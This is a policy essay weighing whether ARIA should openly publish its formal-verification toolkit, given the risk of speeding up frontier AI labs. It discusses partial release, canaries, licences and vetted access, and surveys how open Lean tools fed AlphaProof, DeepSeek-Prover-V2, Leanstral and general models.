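A critic would expect models' skill at proofs about software to track general capability closely, although the study did not cover formal verification and its models are now old. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. ARIA reasoned similarly when it cancelled its machine-learning work. But it then offered the toolkit as training material, which directed public effort back towards skills it expected models to gain regardless.

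An advocate can answer that this test is designed for models, whereas the toolkit is for supervising them. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) treats formal methods as a way for people to oversee arguments too complex to follow by hand. The verifier checks the answer, while a person checks that the question is the right one. A capable model is then less worrying, at least in formal work, because nobody has to trust its proofs. Hendrycks and Mazeika lend some support to this view, since they include firewall design in their research agenda for cyberdefence, which they rate as neglected and tractable, and count making safety features cheaper as a real, if indirect, contribution to safety.

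However, they limit that agenda to work that is clearly defensive and hard to repurpose. A verified firewall meets that condition, but a thousand exercises derived from it to teach a model to reason about network code might not. Ren and colleagues also found that more capable models knew much more that would help a cyberattacker, with a correlation of 86%. They list scalable oversight, under which Miranda defends formal methods, among the areas whose benchmarks correlate with capability.

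ARIA could therefore test this objection. A team could train two copies of a small open model, one on the toolkit's tasks and one on the same number of ordinary coding tasks, and compare their performance on verification and on unrelated subjects. The result might not carry over to a frontier model, but it would be better evidence than intuition, which Ren and colleagues found to be a poor guide to which safety benchmarks track capability. Counting how many programs people verify each year would not be enough, because better models would raise that number even if the toolkit contributed nothing.

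### A release cannot be recalled

ARIA cannot take back code that others have copied under an open licence, whereas it can cancel a funding competition before choosing a winner, as it did in autumn 2025. It also cannot know at release how useful the code will become, because the code may help future models much more than current ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 442*, discusses Numina-Lean-Agent, a system that helps general models work in Lean, and concludes that specialised tools often draw "dramatically better capabilities" out of existing AI systems.

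This asymmetry is a reason to wait when the effects are uncertain, provided that waiting teaches the publisher something. In an invented example, a publisher thinks a release has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Publishing at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average. If a six-month trial would reveal which case is true, the publisher could release the tool only in the good case, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units on average, minus the good lost to the delay. The trial is worth running if that loss is less than 6 units.

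The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of safe AI, adopted a far stricter policy in November 2018. Nate Soares, its executive director, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them. He thought a better basic understanding of AI could help people build more powerful systems as well as safer ones, and he wanted researchers to be able to think without worrying about what they could safely publish. Two years later, MIRI reported that its private research had made limited progress, and it began looking for other approaches.

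Outsiders cannot see what MIRI withheld, so it is hard to judge how much harm withholding it avoided. The comparison with ARIA is also loose, because MIRI could pursue its own ideas in private, whereas a proof toolkit does most of its good when other people use it.

One reply to the irreversibility argument is that the files, though public forever, may matter to a lab's training for only a short time. *Don't build an RL environment startup* warns would-be founders that once models have a skill, the datasets and environments that teach it lose nearly all their value, because the models can then produce cheap data themselves. But the models keep the skill after the files have become worthless, and a critic who fears acceleration is worried about the early period, when the files still help with training.

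A better reply is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an attacker gets into a hospital network through a bug that a proof would have caught, no later release can undo the damage. Waiting also achieves less if another group publishes something equivalent in the meantime. The irreversibility argument therefore supports a trial with a fixed end and a question to answer. It offers little support for keeping the toolkit private indefinitely or for delaying a component whose equivalent anyone can already download.

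### Public money for private training

Labs pay for training environments, which are sets of tasks with an automatic scorer. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, these have become central to how frontier labs train models, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. If ARIA gives such tasks away, taxpayers pay for something that some of the world's best-funded companies would otherwise buy themselves. The companies can spend the savings on anything, including training that has no safety benefit. ARIA, a public body that set out to reduce the risks of advanced AI, would then be partly funding the work that creates them.

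The amounts involved make this concern look less serious. The £18 million that ARIA moved into tooling is about $24 million, roughly a fortieth of the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed, and it also has to pay for theory, databases and interfaces. Savings on that scale won't change any lab's plans. An advocate of open publication can add that subsidies are a normal way to get more of something. Without them, labs will buy tasks that improve their products, and a free supply of verification tasks might shift the mix towards code that comes with proofs.

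These two replies are awkward to combine, because a gift too small to affect how fast labs progress may also be too small to affect what they train on. An advocate could argue that verification tasks are scarce, so a modest number would change what models learn without adding much to the total. But then the cost of the tasks is a poor guide to their value to a lab. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that labs will turn away from tasks that software or low-paid contractors can produce cheaply, and towards tasks that full-time experts spend months building. Mechanize sells training environments and was recruiting engineers to build them, so it has an interest in this forecast. If the forecast is correct, a firewall that specialists have spent a year verifying could be worth more to a lab than its share of ARIA's budget suggests.

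The fairness complaint applies even if the subsidy is trivial, because the firms receiving it could afford to pay and ARIA's licence requires only credit in return. But free roads and weather forecasts also benefit rich companies, and governments seldom withhold them from everyone else for that reason. The subsidy argument is serious only if the tasks also speed up something dangerous.

### Formal reasoning as an input to AI research

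The most obvious risk of releasing verification tools is that they could speed up automated AI research. If models that are good at proofs are also better at improving AI, a release could speed up every later capability, including those unrelated to software security.

Training on proofs could improve a model's general reasoning. Epoch AI quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, who observed that models trained on many kinds of verifiable task develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, without being taught them directly. Proof tasks are verifiable and demand long chains of argument, so they might strengthen habits that a model also uses when it plans an experiment or debugs a training run.

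Verification tools could also speed up frontier labs by making AI agents easier to supervise, which is one of ARIA's own goals. As AI systems take on longer research and development tasks, ARIA wants the toolkit to give people high-quality oversight of that work, and it wants AI systems to be able to extend the toolkit themselves. Ammann describes success as a small human team that can steer, audit and trust the output of a much larger fleet of agents. A frontier lab would want this too. If its researchers currently hold back their agents because they cannot review all the code, a tool that makes review faster would improve oversight and also let the lab run more agents on AI research.

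*Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, an online essay prompted by the founding of a centre for formal mathematics, says that automated proof could help people understand problems in AI safety. But it finds no way to limit which problems superhuman mathematical reasoning could solve, so it cannot rule out the design of agents that pursue goals in the real world.

The lack of a known limit is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence of a large effect. Much AI research is running experiments to see what works. No one has a formal specification for "this architecture will learn faster", so a prover cannot settle that, although it could help with the surrounding software. Formal skill might also help safety researchers first. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* expects formally verified mathematics to advance especially quickly because its training signal is so clean,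 and argues that theoretical work on making AI safe therefore deserves another look. That field has been short of mathematicians, so it would benefit from inexpensive AI that can do mathematics.

The supervision route holds up better against these replies than the other routes do. It requires only that labs find the toolkit useful for their own engineering, not superhuman mathematics or a surprising transfer between skills. How much it matters depends on how often human review limits their research, rather than a shortage of computing power or good ideas.

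### Proof as a business

People in the field have a different worry, which is that investors' enthusiasm for formal methods will not automatically make critical software more secure. The best-known achievements so far are in mathematics. *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's creator, de Moura, lists the medals that AI systems using Lean have won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including a silver for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof in 2024 and a gold for Harmonic's Aristotle in 2025. These results attract money and talent, but they do not make the software in water plants and hospital networks more secure.

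Companies may well move on from competition problems to software, but they will start with customers who can pay, such as chip designers, banks and frontier labs in search of training data. The operator of a small water plant has less to spend, and, as Kleppmann pointed out, much of the cost of insecure software falls on people who did not write it. A free toolkit would lower the verification companies' costs without giving them a new reason to serve the plant.

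*The case for AGI safety products* is more optimistic. It argues that profit and safety align well enough in at least some cases to support companies that exist to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and that companies can usually reach the necessary scale more easily than nonprofits. It concedes that many kinds of safety research do not suit a business. Formal verification of infrastructure may or may not suit one, depending on whether regulators or insurers start to demand it.

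ARIA already partly answers the commercial argument by paying for cybersecurity projects directly. The argument is therefore a weak reason to withhold the tools, but a fairly strong reason not to leave the rest to the market after publishing them. It also undermines any claim that downloads of the toolkit, or investment in companies that use it, measure its contribution to safety.

### Publishing while labs talk of slowing down

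In 2026, some leaders and employees of frontier labs called for slower development of the most capable models. Dalrymple had not raised that possibility when he explained ARIA's decision in November 2025.

Contributing verification tools to training for free helps AI development move faster. If the people who run the labs think development may be moving too fast, a government agency needs a good reason to speed it up. An open release also reaches every developer, including those that have made no commitments, and it could weaken an agreement by helping companies outside it catch up.

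Withholding the toolkit would, however, be a weak way to slow labs down. Labs that want a slower pace can train less, release later, or decline to train on ARIA's tasks even if the tasks are public. Verification might even help a slowdown succeed. Ammann argues that the bottleneck is increasingly whether people can direct AI towards outcomes they can trust. A pause in training would also give defenders time to secure systems, and they could do more in that time with good verification tools.

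The calls for a slower pace weaken Dalrymple's stated reason for publishing more than they weaken the overall case for publishing. ARIA could defend releasing an open toolkit in 2026 by saying it helps defenders and regulators, and accept that labs may train on it. ARIA would have more trouble defending attempts to attract labs to the toolkit, for instance by packaging tasks in the format their training software expects.

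### Why a kernel is a weaker case than a task generator

These arguments are weak when applied to a kernel. Open kernels are already widely used. According to de Moura, every AI system that has reached medal level at the Olympiad with formal proofs has used Lean. Without ARIA's kernel, a lab would lack a scorer for ARIA's languages but would still have one for mathematics and ordinary code. Regulators and customers, however, would be unable to check a proof for themselves. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed test, publishing a kernel adds a good deal to safety and probably little to capability. Publishing the fast, parallel service around a kernel is more debatable, because speed helps a training run but doesn't make a verdict more trustworthy.

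A large generator of graded tasks can keep supplying useful problems as models improve. Some Lean users have wanted one for a while. Jiang (2025), in *on doing RL against Lean R1-style*, asked on a Lean forum whether volunteers could build a massive shared collection of problems, with difficulty rising continuously from school competitions to open research questions. The post quotes Karpathy's advice that the most useful thing supporters of open source can do is build a wide variety of training environments. A critic would fear such environments for the same reason Karpathy recommends them, which is that they help models improve. A regulator doesn't need the practice problems to check a vendor's proof.

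Holding back every exercise could leave the public with a sound kernel and few proofs to check, because models need practice to write ARIA's unfamiliar languages well. And if Mechanize is right about where labs are heading, an automatic task generator will interest them less than a few examples built by experts. Withholding those examples is harder to justify because they are also usable software, such as a verified firewall that someone can install.

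Publishing the firewall also provides much of what is needed for a training exercise, since anyone can delete its proofs and ask a model to restore them. ARIA could still hold back material that is useful only for training, such as difficulty ratings based on how often current models succeed, thousands of automatically generated variations on each problem, and ready-made connections to training software. A well-funded lab could reproduce much of this material, but it would have to do the work itself.

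## The case for publishing only some parts, or on conditions

The parts of a toolkit can have different publication policies. ARIA's programme began with an open policy for the tools and a strict one for the AI models that would use them. The strict policy ended when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work, but a publisher worried about speeding up frontier labs can still hold back a component, delay it or attach conditions to it.

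### An open checker and a guarded prover

In his original thesis, Dalrymple wanted the languages, the proof checker and the interface for training loops built in public. He expected this to speed up adoption and help rival states check each other's AI systems. He wanted the models that search for proofs and train controllers kept in a secure environment. A system that can build a controller to meet any specification can also build one to meet a malicious specification. If that research succeeded, he wrote, it would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents, so initially its outputs "must not proliferate irreversibly."

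ARIA's April 2025 call turned this into conditions for the £18 million grant. The recipient had to be a UK-based non-profit. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board and legal structure, and ARIA named leading AI companies among the possible founders. The board's only mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity. The organisation would have to review every proposed publication, release of model weights, commercial licence or offer of access, even if it was sharing only with another team in ARIA's programme. Its security had to prevent leaks of concrete algorithmic ideas as well as weights. Dalrymple suggested strict confidentiality agreements, rules about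 staff devices, and trade secrets rather than patents.

ARIA's June 2025 call allowed up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Applicants had to explain how they would stop a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence from separating the technology from its mission. They also needed at least £3.6 million from other funders.

When ARIA cancelled this work, it kept the open tools and put the money into them, but it lost the only organisation in the programme whose duties included deciding what was safe to release. ARIA had planned for another group of researchers to look for weaknesses in those decisions. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps the social science research on public preferences, trust and accountability, but describes no successor to the board. The non-profit was also meant to take over maintenance of the toolkit's code when the software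 teams finished in August or September 2027, which partly explains why Ammann still has to find someone to look after it.

The cancellation fits Dalrymple's view that general models would soon acquire the same abilities, because guarding one specialised prover achieves little if labs sell models that are just as good. But the labs then decide who may use the part of the system he considered dangerous.

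His original division would not have satisfied someone worried about acceleration, either. He wanted to prevent misuse of the finished models, so he put the checker and the training interface on the public side. To avoid speeding up labs, ARIA would have to divide the tooling itself into public and restricted parts.

### Keeping the task generator

The simplest division is to publish the kernel and keep the software that generates practice problems private. ARIA could do this without anyone's cooperation, though it would need an exception to its rule that tooling is open by default. Labs would then lack a ready supply of new problems in ARIA's languages. A well-staffed lab could still write its own generator from the public language definitions, so the restriction would only delay it. The delay would be longer if the languages turn out to be unusual.

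An academic group that wants to train a small open prover, or a firm that needs a model fluent in the new languages, would lose more than the labs because it has fewer engineers to spare. Independent auditors would lose a source of test cases. They can test a checker by feeding it thousands of strange programs and false proofs to see whether it accepts something it shouldn't, and the generator would supply many of these.

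ARIA could instead run the generator on its own computers and limit how many problems each user receives. If the cap were 500 a month, for example, a user would need 20 months to collect 10,000, enough for a small training experiment. One month's 500 would be enough to compare two models. Users could pool their allowances, so ARIA would have to check who they were. If the checker were public, a lab could also practise on each problem as often as it liked.

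### Held-out tasks and canary strings

ARIA could also publish most of its problems and keep a sample secret. Some benchmark makers do this because public test questions have leaked into training data. Labs could still train on the published problems, but testing a model on the secret ones would be a way to tell whether it has learned to write proofs or has memorised the published ones.

The secret sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a model solves about 60% of problems, and ARIA compares its score on 200 public problems with its score on 200 secret ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 5 percentage points, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be chance. With 50 problems in each set, that threshold rises to about 20 points. A small gap doesn't show that the lab didn't use ARIA's material, because a model trained on a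 generator's public output should also improve on secret problems from the same generator.

To test a hosted model on the secret set, ARIA would have to send the problems to the developer's servers, where it would no longer control them and logs might preserve them. The developer would need to promise to delete the problems or give ARIA a copy of the model to run in isolation. Academics and small firms would have to ask the set's holder to score their models, and outsiders could not check the problems for weak specifications.

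ARIA could reduce that last drawback in two ways. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the problem set, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change, and it could let a few auditors read the problems in confidence. It already plans similar access for its cybersecurity projects, where it promises to let an independent team of attackers view all of the builders' development and verification work.

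A canary string is a long random label that a publisher puts in every file, along with a request not to train on documents that contain it. Developers can search their training text for the label and remove the files. Outsiders can also test whether a model can reproduce the label. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that reproduces the right one was almost certainly trained on text containing it. But that text may have been an article that quoted the label, and a model that cannot reproduce the label may still have been trained on the files.

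Only the developer can apply the filter, and it misses a file if someone reformats the text or translates it into another proof language without copying the label. Software that converts text into the structured objects Ammann wants often discards comments, so ARIA would have to make the label a permanent field in its toolkit and keep it whenever someone exported the data.

Canary strings also don't stop a lab from using problems it downloaded deliberately for reinforcement learning, since the lab can delete the strings and proofs will still check. They are most useful on test problems, where they protect against accidental collection. On a proof library they would work against ARIA, because models would have even less text from which to learn its languages. They place almost no direct burden on academics, small firms and auditors, though developers who respect them give up data that others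 keep.

### Delay and licence terms

Delaying publication is more attractive for material that loses its training value faster than its practical value. Models may eventually solve every exercise based on a verified firewall while the firewall still protects a water plant. ARIA could therefore publish each exercise once the best models almost always solve it and can learn little more from it.

But a developer with weaker models could learn from an exercise that the leaders find easy. Models may also never reach that point in a language with almost no published material, so the condition for publishing might never be met. A fixed release date avoids keeping the material secret forever, and the publisher can enforce it alone unless someone leaks the files or releases an equivalent.

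ARIA has little time to delay publication. If the software teams keep to the 2025 timetable and finish in August or September 2027, waiting six months would push publication into early 2028, after the programme's planned end. By then, ARIA might no longer be paying anyone to fix bugs or answer questions. A frontier lab could assign engineers to work out undocumented code, but a doctoral student or a small firm might give up. Unless independent auditors got the files early, they would miss the period when design errors are easiest to correct.

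A licence that forbids training would let ARIA publish immediately and still object to how labs use its work. It would probably deter companies that take legal risk seriously. The copyright owner would have to enforce it, and would first have to discover the breach. If a lab trained on ARIA's text, the evidence would be in a private dataset. If it used the checker as a scorer, it would only have to keep a list of passes and failures, and the finished model wouldn't have to contain any of ARIA's code. Many countries also haven't settled when a developer needs permission to train on public text. A lab could also write its own checker from the published definition of the language.

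The restriction would also be hard to word. An agent that reads error messages and tries again is not training, but its successful proofs may become training data months later. Academics who train provers would need an exemption, and small firms without lawyers might avoid the toolkit. Permissively licensed projects such as Mathlib could not include ARIA's proofs without taking on the restriction. Auditors could still check proofs, provided the licence clearly allowed them to use AI tools to do so. ARIA would also have to give up the MIT and Apache licences it now requires, and anyone who had already copied the software under those terms could keep using it. A rule this hard to enforce does not seem worth these drawbacks for a checker that rivals are supposed to share.

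### Vetted access at Anthropic

Vetted access means a publisher checks who people are and what they intend to do before giving them something. Anthropic already does this for cybersecurity work that its public models may refuse. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that the company introduced in October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
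|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

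Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm they have certain security controls. For the Red Team tier, these include background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in the developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. Some acts, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

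The programme absorbs Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. CNA reported that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of a limited group of partners, and there is no comparison with what defenders would have found under open access. Still, the result suggests that a restricted release can produce a lot of defensive work.

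Small organisations find it harder to qualify. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar public credential can join the Red Team tier only if its business registration is at least a year old, it publishes information about its services, at least two of its testers hold certifications in offensive security, and it can show recent work. Individual researchers cannot get beyond the Defense tier. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel a member to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

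An independent auditor needs separate approval from Anthropic to use the model in work for clients. Usually, the auditor's own staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished results. By default, Anthropic retains data from that work, which may include a client's confidential code. An auditor examining Anthropic or one of its competitors therefore depends on permission from a company with an interest in the outcome.

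Anthropic can enforce these rules because the model runs on computers that it or its partners control. Each request comes from an identifiable account and can pass through a filter. If Anthropic discovers misuse or tightens a rule, it can change how it handles later requests. A member who loses access keeps old answers but cannot get new ones.

ARIA would have none of this control if it gave a vetted user a copy of its checker. The user could run the program offline, give a copy to a colleague or connect it to a training run, and ARIA would find out only through an inspection or a leak. A contract could set penalties, and small differences between copies might identify who leaked one, but neither would get the file back.

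ARIA could host the checker instead, but regulators would then have to trust ARIA's computers, and agents wouldn't have the local copies that Ammann wants them to have. Hosting suits a task generator or a secret test set much better, because users can receive problems or scores without seeing the code or test questions behind them.

Vetting also does little to address the concern about acceleration. Anthropic's questions separate defenders from likely attackers, and a frontier lab would easily pass similar checks because it has a security team, a legal department and an obvious professional use for proof tools. ARIA would have to exclude labs by name or make them promise not to use the tools for training, which would raise the same enforcement problem as the licence. Early access is more promising as a way to let infrastructure operators and auditors use the files before everyone else.

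The table applies these options to the toolkit's components. The last row covers the kind of specialised model that ARIA no longer plans to fund.

| Component | Keep all or part private | Canary string | Delay | Licence against training | Vetted users first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and language definitions | Prevents outsiders from checking proofs | Little effect, since labs can run the kernel anyway | Justified for fixing soundness bugs | Labs can write a replacement | Useful for reviewers hunting bugs |
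| Proof libraries | Makes new proofs harder to write | Leaves models less fluent in the languages | Slows every user | Conflicts with permissive libraries | Little benefit |
| Worked examples | Keep a sample for testing | Useful on the test sample | Reasonable if defenders get them early | Breaches are hard to detect | Good for infrastructure operators |
| Task generator | Feasible, but academics and small firms lose most | Easy to strip from the output | Feasible with a fixed end date | Breaches are hard to detect | Good if hosted, with a cap on problems |
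| Fast parallel checking | Labs can rent more processors | No effect on its use as a scorer | Mostly raises labs' costs | Scoring leaves little evidence | Hosting slows down local work |
| Review interfaces | Makes weak specifications harder to find | No clear benefit | Harms auditors | Deters small firms for little gain | Useful for early testing |
| Specialised prover model | ARIA's original plan | Does not restrict use of the model | Allows time for a release review | Hard to enforce once weights are public | Good if hosted |

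## Whether open verification tools have made models better at formal proof

Several AI developers have trained models with open proof tools and published their methods. Their models became better at formal proof, in some cases far better. It is harder to say how much the tools contributed, because the developers also used strong starting models, a lot of computing power and, in some cases, millions of problems that other models had written.

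### What AlphaProof took from Mathlib

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is the best-documented case. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues built it on Lean and Mathlib, both free to download, and describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Its core is a fairly small network of 3 billion parameters, which reads the state of an unfinished proof, suggests the next command and estimates how many steps remain. A search program runs the suggestions in Lean and concentrates on the promising ones.

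The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, leaving out all Lean code so that the network could not memorise formal proofs of its test problems. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, each of which paired the state of a proof with the command its author used next. The commands amount to roughly 5 million tokens, and this stage took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). At that point, all the Lean code in the network's training data had come from this one public library.

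In the main stage, the network attempted millions of problems, Lean checked the results, and the team trained the network on the successful proofs. This took about 80,000 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues note in their supplement that a tenth of the training examples still came from Mathlib. Over a million training steps of 4,096 examples each, that is roughly 1,400 passes through the human proofs. The team evidently expected the human proofs to remain useful, but it does not report a run without them.

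Solve rates on three sets of unseen problems rose during this stage from the level the network had reached by imitating Mathlib. One set came from PutnamBench, a public benchmark of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, restated in Lean. With two minutes of search on one chip, the finished AlphaProof solved 27.9% of 189 held-out Putnam problems. It solved 56.1% when the team trained it further on variations of each target problem, which took about 500 TPU-days per problem.

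Mathlib also supplied the definitions for stating problems, along with theorems and commands that AlphaProof could use in its proofs. The AlphaProof team compiled the most popular commands, which made some of them run six times as fast, and wrote about 100 elementary theorems. Many of the team's additions are now in the public library.

AlphaProof could do little in areas that Mathlib didn't cover. Lean's kernel could have checked a geometry proof, but Mathlib then lacked many of the definitions used in olympiad geometry, such as incircles, and the AlphaProof team found it impractical even to state many of the questions. The team gave the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2. This comes close to a test of what happens when part of an open tool is missing.

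### Turning a million problems into 80 million

People have restated only a tiny fraction of the world's mathematics problems in Lean, because the work is slow. In one well-known project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key theorem, as Tan recounts. Developers therefore train language models to do the translating, which researchers call autoformalisation. Given the exercise "Show that the sum of two odd numbers is even", a translator might write:

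```lean
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Int)
    (hm : m % 2 = 1) (hn : n % 2 = 1) :
    (m + n) % 2 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

Under the two conditions, m and n each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. A prover has to replace the `sorry` with a proof.

Hubert and colleagues used Lean to help train their translator as well as their prover. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's general-purpose models, imitated those explanations to write more, which gave the team about 7,000 examples for training a specialised version of Gemini. That model then retranslated problems for which the team already had a reliable translation, and AlphaProof tried to prove in Lean that the two translations were equivalent. When it succeeded, the team added the new translation to the training set, which grew to about 70,000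 examples.

The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, because the team collected several versions of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved. Mathlib, by comparison, holds a few hundred thousand theorems. Translation used about 100,000 TPU-days, or just under two minutes on one chip per statement. Training the prover on the results took less compute.

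On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got only 60% right on its first attempt. Mistranslated statements could still be useful for training, because the software had AlphaProof try, at random, either to prove or to disprove each statement. If the translator had left out the condition on n in the example above, the statement would be false, since 1 + 0 is odd, and disproving it would still be practice in reasoning. A mistake can also make a statement trivial, for instance by giving it contradictory conditions. The software that assigned problems limited the time spent on such statements by favouring problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and failed on others, and by giving problems AlphaProof had mastered a thousandth of the weight.

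Translation worked much better in some subjects than in others, and AlphaProof did better in those same subjects. The last column below gives its results with 500 TPU-days per problem.

| Subject | Olympiad problems translated correctly | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

This fits the idea that a prover's ability is limited by its supply of tasks. But combinatorics may be harder, both to state in Lean and to prove, and the translation figures are based on a total of 50 problems.

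### Breaking hard problems into easier ones

When a model fails every attempt at a theorem, it learns nothing from it. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, reduced this waste by splitting hard theorems into smaller ones. Their team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Lean and several public collections of Lean problems, including a synthetic one that another research group had released, as well as machine translations. The method has five steps:

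1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, plans a proof in words and writes it as a Lean outline, a series of intermediate claims that each end in `sorry`.
2. A much smaller model with 7 billion parameters tries to prove the claims one at a time. It may use the earlier claims when proving the later ones.
3. If it proves them all, the pieces combine into a complete proof of a theorem that the small model could not prove in one go.
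4. The team pairs each complete proof with the plan in words and trains a 671-billion-parameter model on several hundred such pairs, together with a larger stock of proofs without plans.
5. The large model then goes through reinforcement learning with the GRPO formula. Each round has 256 problems and 32 attempts at each, so Lean has up to 8,192 proofs to check.

The intermediate claims also served as practice problems, and were usually easier than the theorems they came from. Unlike translation, this second way to create more tasks doesn't require new problems in English.

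The finished model proved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. Two smaller open provers from earlier in 2025 had solved seven and eight problems out of 644. On miniF2F, an easier benchmark drawn mostly from school competitions, the model proved 61.9% of the test problems with one attempt at each and 88.9% with 8,192.

DeepSeek-V3 was already good at mathematics in ordinary language, but general-purpose models of the time struggled to write complete Lean proofs. On 15 problems from an American school competition, DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to eight. The prover trained with Lean, which was given the answers in advance, produced formal proofs for six. Ren and colleagues conclude that the gap between informal and formal mathematics is closing. The comparison also suggests that training with Lean partly taught the model to put mathematics it could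 already do into a form a machine could check. That is useful to anyone who needs checkable proofs, but it is a smaller gain in reasoning than the rise in formal scores implies.

### From 49 Putnam problems to 587

Fifteen months later, Mistral AI reported in *Leanstral 1.5* (2 July 2026) that a smaller, free model had solved 587 of 672 PutnamBench problems. The model has 119 billion parameters, about 6 billion of which are active at any time. Mistral AI had aimed for the first Leanstral, released in March, to handle both isolated competition problems and realistic Lean projects, where a proof depends on many other files.

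Leanstral 1.5 trained in two environments, both built around Lean. In one, the model tries to prove or disprove a given theorem and receives Lean's error messages after each failed attempt. In the other, it finishes the proofs in a shared project by editing files, running commands and consulting Lean's language server, the program that shows human users their errors and remaining goals. A modified version of SafeVerify, an existing checking tool, then checks whether the finished work proves the target theorems. The second environment thus reuses software that was written to make Lean more convenient for people.

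Leanstral's score depends heavily on how many tokens it can use. With eight attempts at each problem, the same trained model solved 44 problems when limited to 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 at 200,000, 493 at 1 million and 587 at 4 million. During a long attempt, it reasons, edits and revises its proof, so Lean also helps during the test, and the score does not separate this help from what the model learned in training.

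Mistral AI acknowledged that some provers ranked higher, but under different conditions. Some received guidance in natural language, and others cost far more to run, such as Aleph Prover at $54 to $68 per problem, compared with about $4 for Leanstral. PutnamBench has little room left to measure progress, since a free model that is cheap to run can solve 87% of its problems. Mistral AI has since begun to retire Leanstral 1.5, which will be deprecated on 29 September 2026, though anyone who downloaded the model can keep using it.

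Lean and Mathlib were free to download throughout the period in which the scores rose from 49 to 587, so their availability cannot explain the rise by itself. Models, training methods and the computing used on each problem all changed. Researchers also released new open material, such as problem collections and servers for checking many proofs, but neither DeepSeek's paper nor Mistral's announcement measures how much this material helped. Some of the rise may also be due to models having seen solutions in training. The Putnam problems in the 2025 version dated from 1962 to 2023, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary web text may include natural-language solutions to some historical problems.

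### Proof training in general-purpose models

AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Leanstral are specialized models. Whether open tools speed up frontier labs is mostly a question about the general models those labs sell, which also write emails, build websites and operate other software. Two companies not usually counted as frontier labs have described how they added formal proof to the training of a general model.

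The first is Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. Its LongCat team's paper, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), describes a 560-billion-parameter model for science, code, tool use and formal proof. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter translator to restate competition problems in Lean. It compiled each translation with `sorry` in place of a proof to catch errors in the Lean code, and used another model to discard translations that changed the problem's meaning. Existing provers supplied the first proofs by solving some of the problems. The team trained its own model on these proofs, had it attempt the remaining problems, added the proofs that Lean accepted, and retrained from scratch, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds.

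To check all these proofs, the company's team developed a Lean server based on the Kimina Lean Server, a fast, openly published checking service. The accepted proofs, each with a written line of thought, went into the general model's fine-tuning data alongside science, code and tool use. The team says this gave its model an ability that most language models lack. The later reinforcement learning concentrated on science, code and tool use, so Lean seems to have shaped this model mainly by filtering the text it learned to imitate.

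NVIDIA included formal proof in the reinforcement learning of Nemotron 3 Super, a general model for AI agents. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the company used 21 training environments and 37 datasets, including a new environment for formal proof verification and others for competition mathematics, coding, long documents and resistance to jailbreaks. NVIDIA has released most of its environments as open source in a collection called NeMo Gym. Labs can therefore already get free training environments from a commercial supplier, and ARIA's toolkit would add to that supply.

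Neither company's training method shows how much formal proof contributed to the model's other abilities. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which covers the whole model family, NVIDIA trains on all its environments at once, and scores on a wide range of benchmarks rise together. Proof training might account for much of that rise or none of it. The LongCat team found that mixing subjects in reinforcement learning often made the results worse, so it trained separate experts and merged them afterwards. If subjects can interfere with each other this way, training on proof may not improve a model's other skills.

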